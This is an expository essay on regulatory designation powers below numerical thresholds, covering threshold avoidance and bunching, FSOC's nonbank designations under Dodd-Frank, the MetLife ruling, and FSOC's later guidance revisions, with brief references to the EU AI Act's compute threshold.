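# Powers to designate firms and AI models that fall below a regulatory threshold

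## Thresholds, avoidance and the power to designate below the line

A regulatory threshold is a number in law or guidance above which stricter rules apply. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties under the Digital Services Act. Both examples come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote for the state's governor. A threshold sorts firms, products or AI models into tiers, and members of the same tier share the same duties. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) at George Washington University describes tiers as categories for treating groups of entities differently.

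Some laws give the regulator a designation power, which is legal authority to use its judgement to place a firm, product or model in the stricter tier even when it falls below the threshold. The official decision to place a named firm, product or model there is called a designation. The two main reasons for such a power are that a threshold can miss cases that are small by its measure but dangerous in practice, and that firms that know the threshold can arrange to stay under it.

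### Why regulators use numbers

Policy thresholds are common. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) cites an OECD count of more than 2,500 policies for small and medium-sized firms across the member countries, most of which depend on a firm's employment, turnover or assets. Thresholds are appealing largely because they are easy to administer. An official compares one measured quantity with one fixed value and doesn't have to work out how dangerous the particular firm is.

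A compute threshold also lets firms know early whether the rules will apply to them. The developer of an AI model can estimate its training compute (the amount of calculation used to build the model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) while drawing up the budget. Test results are available only once the model exists, and effects on the public can be observed only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this timing "determination time" and points out that some duties make no sense if developers learn of them late, since a developer cannot easily follow rules about training data after learning at release that they applied all along.

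A number is also hard to dispute. Lawyers can argue for years over whether a lender's failure would endanger the economy, but they can settle much faster whether its assets exceed a stated sum. This holds only if an outsider can check the figure. The same report describes a New York AI rule that let each company decide whether the rule applied to it, and widespread "null compliance" followed. Training compute has a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check.

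A numerical threshold is convenient, but it is only a proxy, and it creates a sudden change in treatment even though most risks rise gradually. *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) describes the result in taxation, where two people in nearly the same situation can owe quite different amounts because they fall on opposite sides of a line. A proxy can also become outdated, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of one that went wrong. Compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, so capable models can fall below the threshold.

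### A lender at €9.9 billion

Suppose a law puts every lender with assets of €10 billion or more into a stricter tier, where extra staff, reports and capital cost each lender €20 million a year. A lender that earns 1% a year on its assets could easily reach €10 billion, but it stops at €9.9 billion. It gives up €1 million a year in earnings on the other €100 million and avoids €20 million a year in costs. Its failure would do almost exactly as much damage as the failure of a lender at €10 billion.

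The lender would have to grow to €11.9 billion before the extra profit covered the cost of the tier, so at any size from €10 billion up to that point it would be worse off than at €9.9 billion. Economists call a jump in cost at a threshold a notch. Kleven (2016), in the standard review, *Bunching*, contrasts notches with kinks, where the rate changes at a threshold but the total does not jump, as when a higher income tax rate applies only to each further euro earned.

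If many lenders make the same calculation, a chart of lenders by size will show a hump just below €10 billion and a dip just above. An unusual concentration of cases just below a threshold is called bunching. It is the usual statistical sign of threshold avoidance, which means arranging size, reporting or design to stay just below the threshold. Researchers typically measure bunching by fitting a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution and counting how many cases near the threshold exceed that curve.

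Our lender can get below the threshold by lending less or by splitting into two companies of about €5 billion each. If the threshold applies only to the year-end balance sheet, the lender can also sell loans in the last week of December and buy them back in January. Lending less shrinks the business a little, but the other two methods mostly change its measured size.

### How much avoidance there is

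The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* cites studies that find a disproportionate number of small firms just below the point where they would lose regulatory relief, and public companies bunching below stock-market size thresholds. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) explains that solid evidence on the cost of disclosure rules is scarce partly because public firms can manipulate their size to avoid the rules.

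*Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* studied a $75 million threshold in US securities law, which is based on a company's public float (roughly, the value of the shares that outside investors hold). It found no detectable bunching before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, and modest bunching from 2003 to 2015, nearly all of it before 2010. The paper takes this as a reason to doubt that the burden is as heavy as companies say, but cautions that the cost to a firm of managing its float can't be observed. Modest bunching could mean that the burden is light or that avoiding it is expensive.

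A small hump in the number of firms just below a threshold may also understate the threshold's effect, because the effect can extend far above the line. Jysmä and colleagues studied a Finnish payroll tax that, from 1973 to 2009, charged firms about 2.5 percentage points more once their annual capital depreciation passed €50,500. The number of firms above the line was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the shortfall extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold. Bunching studies cover only a narrow window around the line and would miss most of that shortfall.

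The mechanism is simple enough to write down. Let a share *q* of small firms become large each year, and a share *h* of large firms become small. The population settles where the two flows balance, with large firms making up

*q* / (*q* + *h*)

of the total. Now let a threshold deter a fraction *p* of the firms that would have crossed. Growth falls from *q* to (1 − *p*)*q*, and the share of large firms settles at

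(1 − *p*)*q* / ((1 − *p*)*q* + *h*).

With *q* and *h* both at 10% and *p* at 20% (numbers chosen for illustration), the share of large firms falls from 50% to about 44%. A firm that holds back this year starts next year from a lower base, and the missed growth accumulates. Jysmä and colleagues also estimate that the tax reduced employment, capital and value added at the firms it affected by about 10%. The conventional comparison of firms above and below the line showed almost no effect, because it counted firms that had stayed small to avoid the tax as unaffected. The Finnish threshold was in place for 36 years, so a newer one may well have had a smaller effect.

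Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, show that tiered rules can still raise the net benefit of regulation, because a uniform rule places a heavier burden on a small firm relative to its size. They also find that tiered rules discourage growth as a side effect.

### Three legal designs, and three other remedies

The simplest design is a fixed threshold with no exceptions. A €10 billion threshold, for example, puts a lender at €10 billion in the tier and leaves out one at €9.9 billion, regardless of any evidence about how risky either is.

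A rebuttable presumption treats every case above a threshold as covered unless the regulated party proves otherwise. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, as *Beyond Training* (2026) describes, but its developer may argue that the model is an exception. On its own, such a presumption can only exempt cases above the threshold, so it does not affect the lender at €9.9 billion.

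A designation power lets the regulator bring in the lender at €9.9 billion by giving reasons why it belongs with the larger ones. The burden of proof usually shifts to the regulator, which must show that the firm is not harmless, whereas a firm presumed to be covered because it is above the threshold must show that it is harmless. The AI Act contains both a presumption of this kind and a power to designate below the threshold.

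Regulators have three other answers to avoidance that are easy to confuse with a designation power, but each still relies on a numerical threshold that firms can plan around. Lowering the threshold to €9 billion catches our lender but creates the same incentive to stay at €8.9 billion. Averaging the balance over time, for example across four quarters, prevents a lender from escaping through a December loan sale but doesn't catch one that stays at €9.9 billion all year. Counting companies under common control as one prevents a firm from escaping by splitting in two but doesn't catch a single company just under the threshold.

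### Rules, standards and two kinds of error

Legal theorists would describe a threshold as a rule and a designation power as a standard. A speed limit is a rule because its content is fixed beforehand, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides case by case what is reasonable. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the question of when a law's content is settled from the question of how detailed the law is. A designation power is therefore still a standard even if the statute lists a dozen factors, provided an official decides how to weigh them only when a case comes up.

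The trade-off between rules and standards is partly about how much work each requires. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules take more work to write, because their content must be settled in advance, while standards take more work to use, both for people predicting what the law requires and for officials applying it. Rules therefore make more sense when many similar cases recur, and standards when cases are few and varied. A threshold with a designation power applies a rule to most cases and a standard to the rest.

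Kaplow's second point is that people tend to follow a rule more closely when they can easily find out what it requires. The lender at €9.9 billion knows exactly what the rule requires and has complied, but a later designation would still take away the lighter treatment it had planned on. The designation does not usually punish the lender for having complied, because the new duties apply from the decision onwards.

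Any way of sorting cases misses some risky ones and catches some harmless ones. Of two lenders at €9.9 billion, one might fund itself with overnight borrowing and be at risk of collapse within a week, while the other has steady household deposits. A bright line leaves out both, so it misses the risky one. A designation power lets the regulator correct that error, but also lets it designate the second lender by mistake. A wrongly designated lender pays €20 million a year, knows it, and can hire lawyers, whereas the people exposed to a risky lender that the regulator missed probably do not know they are exposed until it fails.

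That imbalance is one reason critics of discretionary powers worry about capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour those it regulates or a political patron. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation that regulation drifts towards industry groups over time because they have more resources than the scattered public and more at stake. Fast innovation, concentrated resources and an industry that knows more than its regulator all strengthen this drift. Lobbyists can also try to influence a threshold while legislators are choosing the number, but a designation power lets them continue afterwards, case by case, and a regulator can favour a firm by never opening a review. A bad decision doesn't prove capture, however, because an honest official with poor information will also make both kinds of error.

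### Six regimes and five questions

Six existing regimes include some version of this power. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. A court has tested this power in a leading case, and the council has rewritten its guidance more than once. The regime for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which must hold extra capital because their failure would harm the world economy, begins with a score. Supervisors may then use supervisory judgement, a limited discretion that allows a reasoned departure from the formula's result.

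The EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest digital platforms, is useful because it combines a presumption and a designation power in one statute. US water law has the longest record of the six, and shows that such powers also apply to individual farms and stormwater drains. Avoidance was unusually plain in US export control, where chip makers built products just under the published performance limits and officials responded with letters to individual companies. The EU AI Act applies the idea to AI models, using a threshold based on training compute, which may track risk less closely than the other regimes' thresholds do.

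The same questions apply to each power. What triggers a review: a formula, a petition, an alert from outside experts, or an official's own initiative? What must the regulator prove before it designates? Who can contest the outcome, and does that include a neighbour or rival who wanted a designation the regulator did not make? How does a designation end? How often has the regulator used the power? A power with few recorded uses may have no practical effect, or the threat of designation may work well enough that regulators seldom need to use it.

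## The US power to designate nonbank financial companies, and the MetLife ruling

The first of the six regimes came out of the 2008 financial crisis. Several firms at the centre of the crisis, such as the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, were outside the Federal Reserve's supervision of groups that own banks. The insurer American International Group (AIG) received a federal bailout of $182 billion, according to *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake* (Gelzinis 2017), a brief for the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and Section 113 lets FSOC put a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer or a consumer lender, under Federal Reserve supervision.

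Congress applied stricter standards to groups that own banks if they had at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold it later raised to $250 billion. It set no size threshold for nonbanks, so every designation is a judgement about one company. Size figures entered the process only because FSOC wrote its own screen two years after the law passed.

### What section 113 requires

Section 113, codified as *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), gives FSOC two alternative grounds for designating a company. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The second is that the company's activities could pose the same threat even if it is financially healthy, because of what they are, how large or concentrated they are, how the company combines them, or how closely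 they tie it to other firms.

FSOC must consider ten listed factors on either ground. They include how much the company borrows, how closely it is tied to other large financial firms, how far households and businesses depend on it for credit, and how heavily other agencies already regulate it. An eleventh item, which later became central to an argument about cost, allows "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate".

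A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair, who is the Treasury Secretary. With ten voting members, that means seven votes. The members cannot delegate the decision to staff. Ending a designation takes the same majority, so FSOC cannot designate or release a company without the Secretary's vote.

FSOC must first send the company a proposed decision with reasons. The company then has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which FSOC must schedule within another 30 days. The company can submit written material, but FSOC decides whether to allow oral presentations. FSOC must issue a final decision within 60 days of the hearing. In an emergency, FSOC can waive or alter these steps by another two-thirds vote, provided it tells the company within 24 hours and offers a hearing afterwards.

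FSOC must review each designation at least once a year and end any that no longer meets the test. A designated company has 30 days to sue, either in its home district or in Washington, DC. The judge may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual US standard for an agency decision that lacks adequate reasons, and can either dismiss the case or order FSOC to rescind the designation. Section 113 gives this right only to the designated company and contains no similar route for a competitor, or for a member of the public who thinks FSOC wrongly left a company out.

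After designation, the company has 180 days to register with the Federal Reserve, under the US Code's *Registration of nonbank financial companies supervised by the Board of Governors*. The Federal Reserve must set rules for it on capital, borrowing, liquidity (ready access to cash), risk management, concentration of exposures and plans for an orderly failure. Congress wanted to avoid notches, so when FSOC recommends standards to the Federal Reserve, it must try to ensure that small changes in a company do not cause "sharp, discontinuous changes" in the standards that apply.

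### The anti-evasion clause

Section 113 covers only nonbank financial companies. To count as one under section 102 of the Act, a company must get at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities or have at least 85% of its assets related to them. A lender could therefore leave the definition by buying enough nonfinancial businesses. If supermarkets made up 20% of its revenue and 20% of its assets, it would fall outside the definition however large its loan book.

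Section 113(c) deals with that possibility. FSOC may act on its own initiative or at the Federal Reserve's request, by the usual two-thirds vote. It must find that distress in the company's financial activities, or the nature and scale of those activities, *would* threaten US financial stability, which is a stricter test than the *could* of an ordinary designation. It must also find that the company "is organized or operates in such a manner as to evade" this part of the Act.

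Only the group's financial activities then come under supervision. The supermarkets are not supervised, and neither is internal work such as managing the group's own cash and staff benefits. The company may move its financial business into a separate holding company for the Federal Reserve to supervise, and the Federal Reserve may order it to do so. FSOC must also report its reasons to Congress. The company keeps the same rights to a hearing, a yearly review and a lawsuit.

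It is unclear how much intent "evade" requires. When commenters asked FSOC in 2012 to define the reach of the clause, FSOC kept to the wording of the Act. It did not rely on the clause for any of its four designations. FSOC does not need the clause to act against a company that merely keeps its balance sheet small, because the ordinary power in section 113(a) has no minimum size.

### The three-stage process of 2012

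The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012), a rule with guidance attached, set out three stages of review. Stage 1 was a numerical screen using data that was public or that regulators already held. A company moved to Stage 2 if it met the asset threshold and at least one of five other thresholds.

| Measure | Stage 1 figure | What FSOC wanted to capture |
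|---|---|---|
| Total consolidated assets | $50 billion | Size |
| Credit default swaps on the company (contracts that pay out if it defaults) | $30 billion, gross | How many institutions its failure might hurt |
| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion | Ties to trading partners |
| Total debt | $20 billion | Ties to lenders |
| Ratio of assets to equity | 15 to 1 | Thin capital |
| Debt due within 12 months, as a share of assets | 10% | Reliance on short-term funding |

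A company had to meet the asset figure, so a finance company with $49 billion in assets did not meet the screen even if it had borrowed 30 times its capital. An insurer with $60 billion in assets also did not meet the screen if it was below all five other figures. FSOC took the $50 billion figure from the threshold for bank groups and checked several of the other figures against the crisis. Bear Stearns, Countrywide and Lehman Brothers would have met the debt figure, and those three and IndyMac would have met the leverage figure. FSOC estimated in 2012 that fewer than 50 companies met the screen.

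Some details of the screen made it harder to game. FSOC counted subsidiaries and could add together separate funds run by the same adviser, so splitting a business would not reliably keep it below the thresholds. FSOC also planned to rerun the screen every quarter, though a company could still try to look small on those four known dates each year. Commenters had asked for averages over several periods, so that a brief spike would not count against a company, but FSOC preferred to use the latest figures and consider unusual events in Stage 2.

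The more important protection was that FSOC kept the right to review any nonbank financial company it thought might threaten financial stability, whether or not the company met the Stage 1 thresholds. FSOC reasoned that data on some companies, particularly hedge funds and private equity firms, were too limited for the screen to work, and that uniform thresholds could miss risks specific to one company. Some commenters welcomed this discretion, while others complained of the uncertainty. Several wanted FSOC to explain itself whenever it reviewed a company that had not met the thresholds. FSOC offered no such explanation at Stage 2, only the notice that every company received on reaching Stage 3 and the written reasons that came with a proposed designation.

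Crossing the $50 billion line also had milder consequences than crossing the €10 billion line in the example of the lender at €9.9 billion, whose costs would jump by €20 million a year. A company that reached $50 billion faced a closer look, and nothing more unless FSOC went on to designate it. FSOC argued that the later stages avoided "cliff effects" for companies only just over the line. A company might still have preferred to stay under $50 billion, which lowered its chances of a review but did not rule one out.

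In Stage 2, staff studied each company on six factors, normally without its knowledge. Three concerned the damage its distress might do to others: size, interconnectedness, and substitutability (whether other firms could take over its services). The other three concerned how vulnerable the company was to distress: leverage, liquidity risk (including long-term assets funded by short-term debt), and existing regulation.

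A company learned it was under review at Stage 3, when FSOC sent it a notice, asked for internal information and allowed at least 30 days for a reply. Once FSOC had declared its evidence complete, it had 180 days to propose a designation or it had to start again with a new notice. FSOC kept the names of companies under review confidential until a final decision, so that markets would not mistake a review for a decision to designate.

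The guidance also defined the "threat to financial stability" that FSOC had to show. It meant damage to financial markets or lending severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". FSOC expected distress to spread in three main ways: the company's creditors and trading partners could take losses (exposure), the company could sell off assets and drive down prices (asset liquidation), or it could stop providing a service that nobody else could supply quickly. FSOC said it would not weigh costs against benefits when deciding on individual companies, because the Act did not list cost among the factors.

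### Four designations

Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner hoped to make the first designations in 2012, according to the US Treasury, but they came on 8 July 2013. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013) records a unanimous vote to designate AIG. In its published reasons, the Council (2013) relied on the first ground, the threat that AIG's distress could pose.

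FSOC designated GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, on the same day. GE Capital borrowed heavily in short-term markets and was a major lender to American businesses, so a loss of funding could have forced it to sell assets and cut off credit. It then shed more than half its assets, and FSOC removed the designation in June 2016.

FSOC then designated the life insurer Prudential on 19 September 2013, by seven votes to two. It feared that many policyholders might withdraw their savings at once and force Prudential into a fire sale of its assets. Roy Woodall, the council's independent insurance expert, dissented, arguing that this scenario reflected a misunderstanding of how life insurance works. Edward DeMarco, the acting head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, also voted no. FSOC rescinded the designation in October 2018.

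MetLife, another life insurer, was the last company FSOC designated. FSOC told MetLife on 16 July 2013 that it had reached Stage 3. Over the following year, FSOC staff met the company's representatives 12 times, and MetLife handed over more than 21,000 pages. FSOC proposed a designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and voted nine to one in favour on 18 December. Woodall voted against, and again thought the scenarios implausible. FSOC's main reasons were that MetLife's trading partners could suffer large losses, that the company might have to sell assets fast enough to disrupt markets, that existing regulators could not prevent either, and that the company's complexity would make a failure slow and difficult to manage.

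The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) ended AIG's designation through its yearly review, as its *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* for the release sets out. FSOC had reviewed AIG several times before and kept it in the tier. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, asked what was different this time and quoted FSOC's answer that changes since 2013 had materially affected its conclusions. The vote on 29 September 2017 was six to three, exactly the two-thirds needed, so one more vote against would have kept AIG in the tier. *And Then There Was One* (2017), a note by the law firm Dechert, lists the three against as the heads of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Gelzinis granted that AIG was much smaller and simpler than at the height of the crisis, but still considered releasing a $500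 billion insurer a mistake.

After Prudential's release, no company remained designated under section 113. All four designated companies had been several times larger than the $50 billion screen, so FSOC never used its reserved right to designate a company below it. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that FSOC selected no company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. The committee responsible for designations did not meet in that time, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. FSOC told the auditors that the committee had no companies to consider.

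### MetLife goes to court

MetLife sued in January 2015, and on 30 March 2016 the US District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded the designation by an order in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) explained the reasons in a separate opinion in the same case.

MetLife first argued that section 113 did not apply to it. More than 30% of its assets and 25% of its revenue were abroad, and it claimed that foreign insurance did not count as "financial" under the statute. If that were right, MetLife would have failed both 85% tests. FSOC replied that when MetLife sought financial holding company status in 2000, it had assured the Federal Reserve that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were engaged in financial activities. Collyer sided with FSOC, holding that the foreign businesses were at the very least assets "related to" financial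 activities, which was enough to meet the asset test.

The law required the judge to defer to FSOC on the designation itself so long as its judgement had a rational basis. She still ruled against FSOC, because it had departed from its own guidance on two points without admitting it and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

### The likelihood of distress

The first departure was that FSOC used all six headings to judge the effects of distress at MetLife, although the 2012 guidance had reserved three of them for a company's vulnerability. FSOC assumed serious trouble at MetLife and asked what would happen next, without assessing how likely that trouble was.

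FSOC answered that a weakness such as heavy debt both makes a company more likely to fail and means that more lenders are hurt if it does. The guidance offers some support for this, since its passage on leverage mentions both effects. FSOC also distinguished a company's vulnerability to distress from the likelihood of distress, and said that neither the Act nor the guidance required it to estimate that likelihood. Collyer found this distinction untenable. According to the guidance, companies with high leverage, liquidity risk and little regulation were "more likely to be more vulnerable" to distress, which she took as a commitment to consider likelihood.

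At oral argument, FSOC argued as a fallback that if it had changed its approach, it had explained why, because a likelihood test would be "unduly high and falsely precise". Collyer thought this argument came too late. The quoted phrase also came from a passage about what the Act required, not about FSOC's guidance. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, and that it need not prove the new policy is better. FSOC could not rely on that rule while denying that it had changed its approach.

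In this part of the ruling, Collyer held only that FSOC had said it would assess vulnerability and then had not done so. She did not hold that Dodd-Frank requires FSOC to estimate how likely a company is to fail. Under this part of the opinion, FSOC could have designated MetLife without assessing its vulnerability if it had openly dropped that step and explained why.

Collyer's reading of the vulnerability headings seems better than FSOC's, which leaves no difference between the two groups of headings that FSOC carefully separated in its guidance. MetLife had also relied on the guidance for years in its submissions. Published guidance is most of what a company has to go on when the statute sets no threshold, and it loses its value if the regulator can abandon it in the middle of a case. FSOC still has a fair argument. In the same guidance, it defined material distress as imminent danger of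 insolvency or default, and said it would examine the impact of that distress during a period of general financial stress and a weak economy. That sounds like an instruction to assume the worst and trace the consequences. Congress also used the word "could", which suggests a low bar.

### The size of the losses

FSOC's second departure from its guidance was that it did not show that MetLife's distress would be severe enough to damage the broader economy. Collyer found that FSOC had listed exposures without projecting any losses. For example, FSOC wrote that investors holding $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife-backed security "could sustain losses". It did not estimate those losses or explain which institutions would get into difficulty as a result and how that would harm the wider economy.

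The dispute over collateral shows the problem. MetLife wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion from the exposures because collateral covered that amount. FSOC refused. A creditor who holds collateral may avoid a loss by selling it, but the sale pushes down prices and hurts other owners of similar assets. Such sales did great damage in 2008, but this argument moves the harm from the exposure channel to the asset-liquidation channel, and FSOC did not quantify the harm through either. FSOC also declined to account for the share of their money creditors would probably recover.

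Collyer noted that this kind of evidence, which shows how closely a company is connected to others, would have suited the second ground in section 113, the nature and scale of a company's activities. FSOC had chosen to rely only on the first ground, which required it to link MetLife's distress to serious economic damage, and she wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

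### Whether FSOC had to consider cost

FSOC had ruled out cost-benefit analysis in 2012 and had not changed its position, so on cost Collyer relied instead on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary". The agency had decided to regulate without considering cost, although it estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year. The Supreme Court held that "appropriate" naturally includes cost, and that no regulation is appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good.

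FSOC argued that Congress had expressly required cost-benefit analysis elsewhere in Dodd-Frank but not in section 113. Collyer answered that the Supreme Court had rejected the same argument in *Michigan*. FSOC also argued that section 113 refers only to "risk-related" factors, and that the cost to MetLife had no bearing on whether MetLife's distress could threaten the country. Collyer disagreed, because billions of dollars in new costs might weaken MetLife and make distress more likely. MetLife had made this argument, and FSOC had never responded to it.

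Finally, FSOC argued that any costs would come from standards for designated insurers that the Federal Reserve had not yet written. Collyer held that FSOC could not defend its decision on that basis, because when it made the decision it had called cost irrelevant and had not said it would consider cost later. She also found it inconsistent to count the benefits of unwritten rules while ignoring their costs.

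The cost ruling has a weaker legal basis than the ruling on the guidance. In *Michigan*, "appropriate" governed the decision whether to regulate at all, whereas in section 113 it describes only the additional risk factors that FSOC may choose to consider. Earlier appeals-court decisions had also held that agencies need not weigh costs and benefits unless Congress tells them to, and Collyer said only that this principle "may not survive" *Michigan*. Her link between cost and risk also depends on the guidance. She read "risk-related" to include MetLife's own risk of distress because FSOC had said that several of the statutory factors measured vulnerability. If FSOC had properly abandoned that view, the link would have been harder to make.

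As policy, though, the case for considering cost is strong, and it shows why likelihood matters too. Let *D* be the damage that a company's failure would do, and let designation reduce the yearly chance of failure from *p* to *p*′. The expected benefit per year is

(*p* − *p*′) × *D*.

Suppose a firm's failure would do $500 billion of damage, and designation halves the annual chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 (figures invented for illustration). The benefit is then $250 million a year, which would justify an annual cost of $100 million. If the chance was only 1 in 10,000 before designation, halving it is worth $25 million a year, and the same cost would exceed the benefit. In the MetLife case, FSOC considered only the damage, *D*.

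The same calculation also explains FSOC's complaint about false precision. Large insurers seldom fail, so there is little evidence to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure from a 1 in 10,000 chance, yet the choice between them changes the result tenfold. A court that demanded a firm estimate could block almost any designation made before a crisis, when the power is most useful. Collyer did not demand one, and FSOC could have tried a range of assumptions or explained in words why MetLife was vulnerable. But the Act allowed her only to dismiss the case or have the designation rescinded, so she could not keep MetLife under supervision while FSOC repaired its reasoning.

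### The abandoned appeal

FSOC appealed within days, and the appeals court in Washington heard arguments in October 2016. The Trump administration took office three months later and ordered a review of the designation process. In January 2018, FSOC and MetLife jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, which it did.

As a result, no higher court has decided whether section 113 requires FSOC to consider cost, and other judges are free to disagree with the district court's opinion. FSOC could have started a new review of MetLife with fuller reasons, but it never did. FSOC adopted both disputed requirements in its 2019 guidance and dropped them in 2023. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would restore them.

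## How guidance has loosened and tightened the same US power since 2019

The designation test in section 113 has stayed the same since Congress passed it in 2010, but FSOC has twice rewritten its guidance on how it will apply the test. The 2019 version made the power much harder to use, and the 2023 version removed the main obstacles. A third rewrite, proposed in March 2026, would restore those obstacles and add another.

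The guidance does not bind companies, and FSOC may depart from it. But since the MetLife ruling, FSOC has had good reason to admit and explain any departure. If it promises extra steps, a designated company can accuse it of skipping them. In March 2019 FSOC also made the guidance slower to change by adopting a rule that commits it to invite public comment before any amendment. The 2019 rewrite took nearly 11 months from proposal to taking effect, and the 2023 rewrite took nearly nine.

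| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must FSOC address market-wide activities first? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the benefits of designation justify its costs? | Yes | No cost-benefit test | Yes, counting effects on economic growth |
| Does FSOC assess how likely the company is to get into distress? | Yes | No | Yes, but it need not find distress likely |
| What is a "threat to financial stability"? | One that could do "severe damage" to the economy | One that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" again |
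| How can a company avoid designation? | FSOC points out the risks early so that the company can reduce them | The same, but FSOC gives no advice and does not wait for promised changes | FSOC identifies possible fixes and generally expects results within 180 days |

### Activities before companies

The biggest change in 2019 was that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) adopted an "activities-based approach", in which it would first look for risky products or practices across a whole market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that could not solve the problem. FSOC's 2026 proposal, published in the Federal Register, would restore this order of steps.

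Under this approach, FSOC first monitors markets for possible dangers. For each one, it asks what could set it off, how it would spread, how much it would harm the financial system, and whether that harm could significantly damage the wider economy. If the danger merits action, FSOC then works with the responsible regulators, usually informally. Under the 2026 proposal, it could also write to an agency to request a written plan and timetable by a set date.

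If the agency's response is inadequate, FSOC can publish a recommendation under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act. It must first consult the agency and invite public comment, and under the proposal either the agency or FSOC would have to weigh costs and benefits. The recommendation is not binding. If no regulator covers the activity, FSOC can ask Congress for a new law.

Suppose ten lenders all fund five-year business loans with money they must repay overnight. If FSOC designates the largest, the other nine carry on as before, and some of the largest lender's business may move to them because their costs are lower. A rule on overnight funding would cover all ten. FSOC argues in its 2026 proposal that action on activities, such as this rule, keeps risk from moving to less regulated firms and keeps competition fair. In 2019, it also said that existing regulators usually know more about the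 companies and markets they oversee.

When the U.S. Treasury announced the proposal, Secretary Scott Bessent argued for starting with activities. Industry has generally agreed. FSOC received 26 comment letters on its 2019 draft, 16 of them from companies or trade associations, and counted 20 as broadly supportive. ICI, the trade body for investment funds, welcomed the return to this approach in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026).

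The case against the 2019 process is mostly about delay. In its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), FSOC, then under the Biden administration, objected that the process left it waiting for other regulators while a threat grew. It put designation on an "equal footing" with its other powers, but still expected to handle most risks by working with existing regulators. Even some of the six commenters who had opposed the 2019 draft accepted that an activities-based approach was sometimes appropriate, so the disagreement is about whether FSOC must try that approach first.

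The law professors Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2019 that the two approaches complement each other and that FSOC needs both. They thought the activities-based approach was especially weak in the United States, where financial regulation is split among many agencies. For example, a company might sell insurance, lend securities and trade derivatives, each under a different regulator. Even if none of these activities looked alarming across its market as a whole, the company could fail if it had little capital and lost money on all three at once.

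FSOC conceded much of this in 2026. It named delay as the main economic cost of its proposal, because some threats "could be addressed more effectively" by designating a company. The proposal would leave FSOC's emergency power intact, but using that power also requires a two-thirds vote. Starting with activities makes sense for the ten lenders, whose problem is a shared practice, but much less sense when the danger comes from one company's particular mix of businesses. A fixed order requires FSOC to follow the same steps in both cases.

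### Costs and the chance of failure

In 2019 FSOC adopted the two requirements that the MetLife judge had faulted it for neglecting. It would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, and as part of that comparison it would assess how likely the company was to get into serious distress. FSOC dropped both in 2023. It argued that neither was among the factors Congress had listed for FSOC to consider, and that crises are too unpredictable for a useful estimate of costs and benefits. It also feared that assessing a company's chance of failure could start a run on it.

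Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would quantify costs and benefits where it reasonably could, using ranges if necessary, and explain why where it could not. The main benefit is making a financial crisis less likely or less severe. The costs include the company's spending on compliance, extra capital and liquid assets, as well as any effect on the price and supply of credit in the wider economy.

FSOC must estimate the company's costs before it knows which standards the company will face, because the Federal Reserve sets them only after designation. For a company that does mostly bank-like business, FSOC could use the cost of the rules for banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets. It offers no comparable estimate for insurers, although three of the four companies it has designated were insurers.

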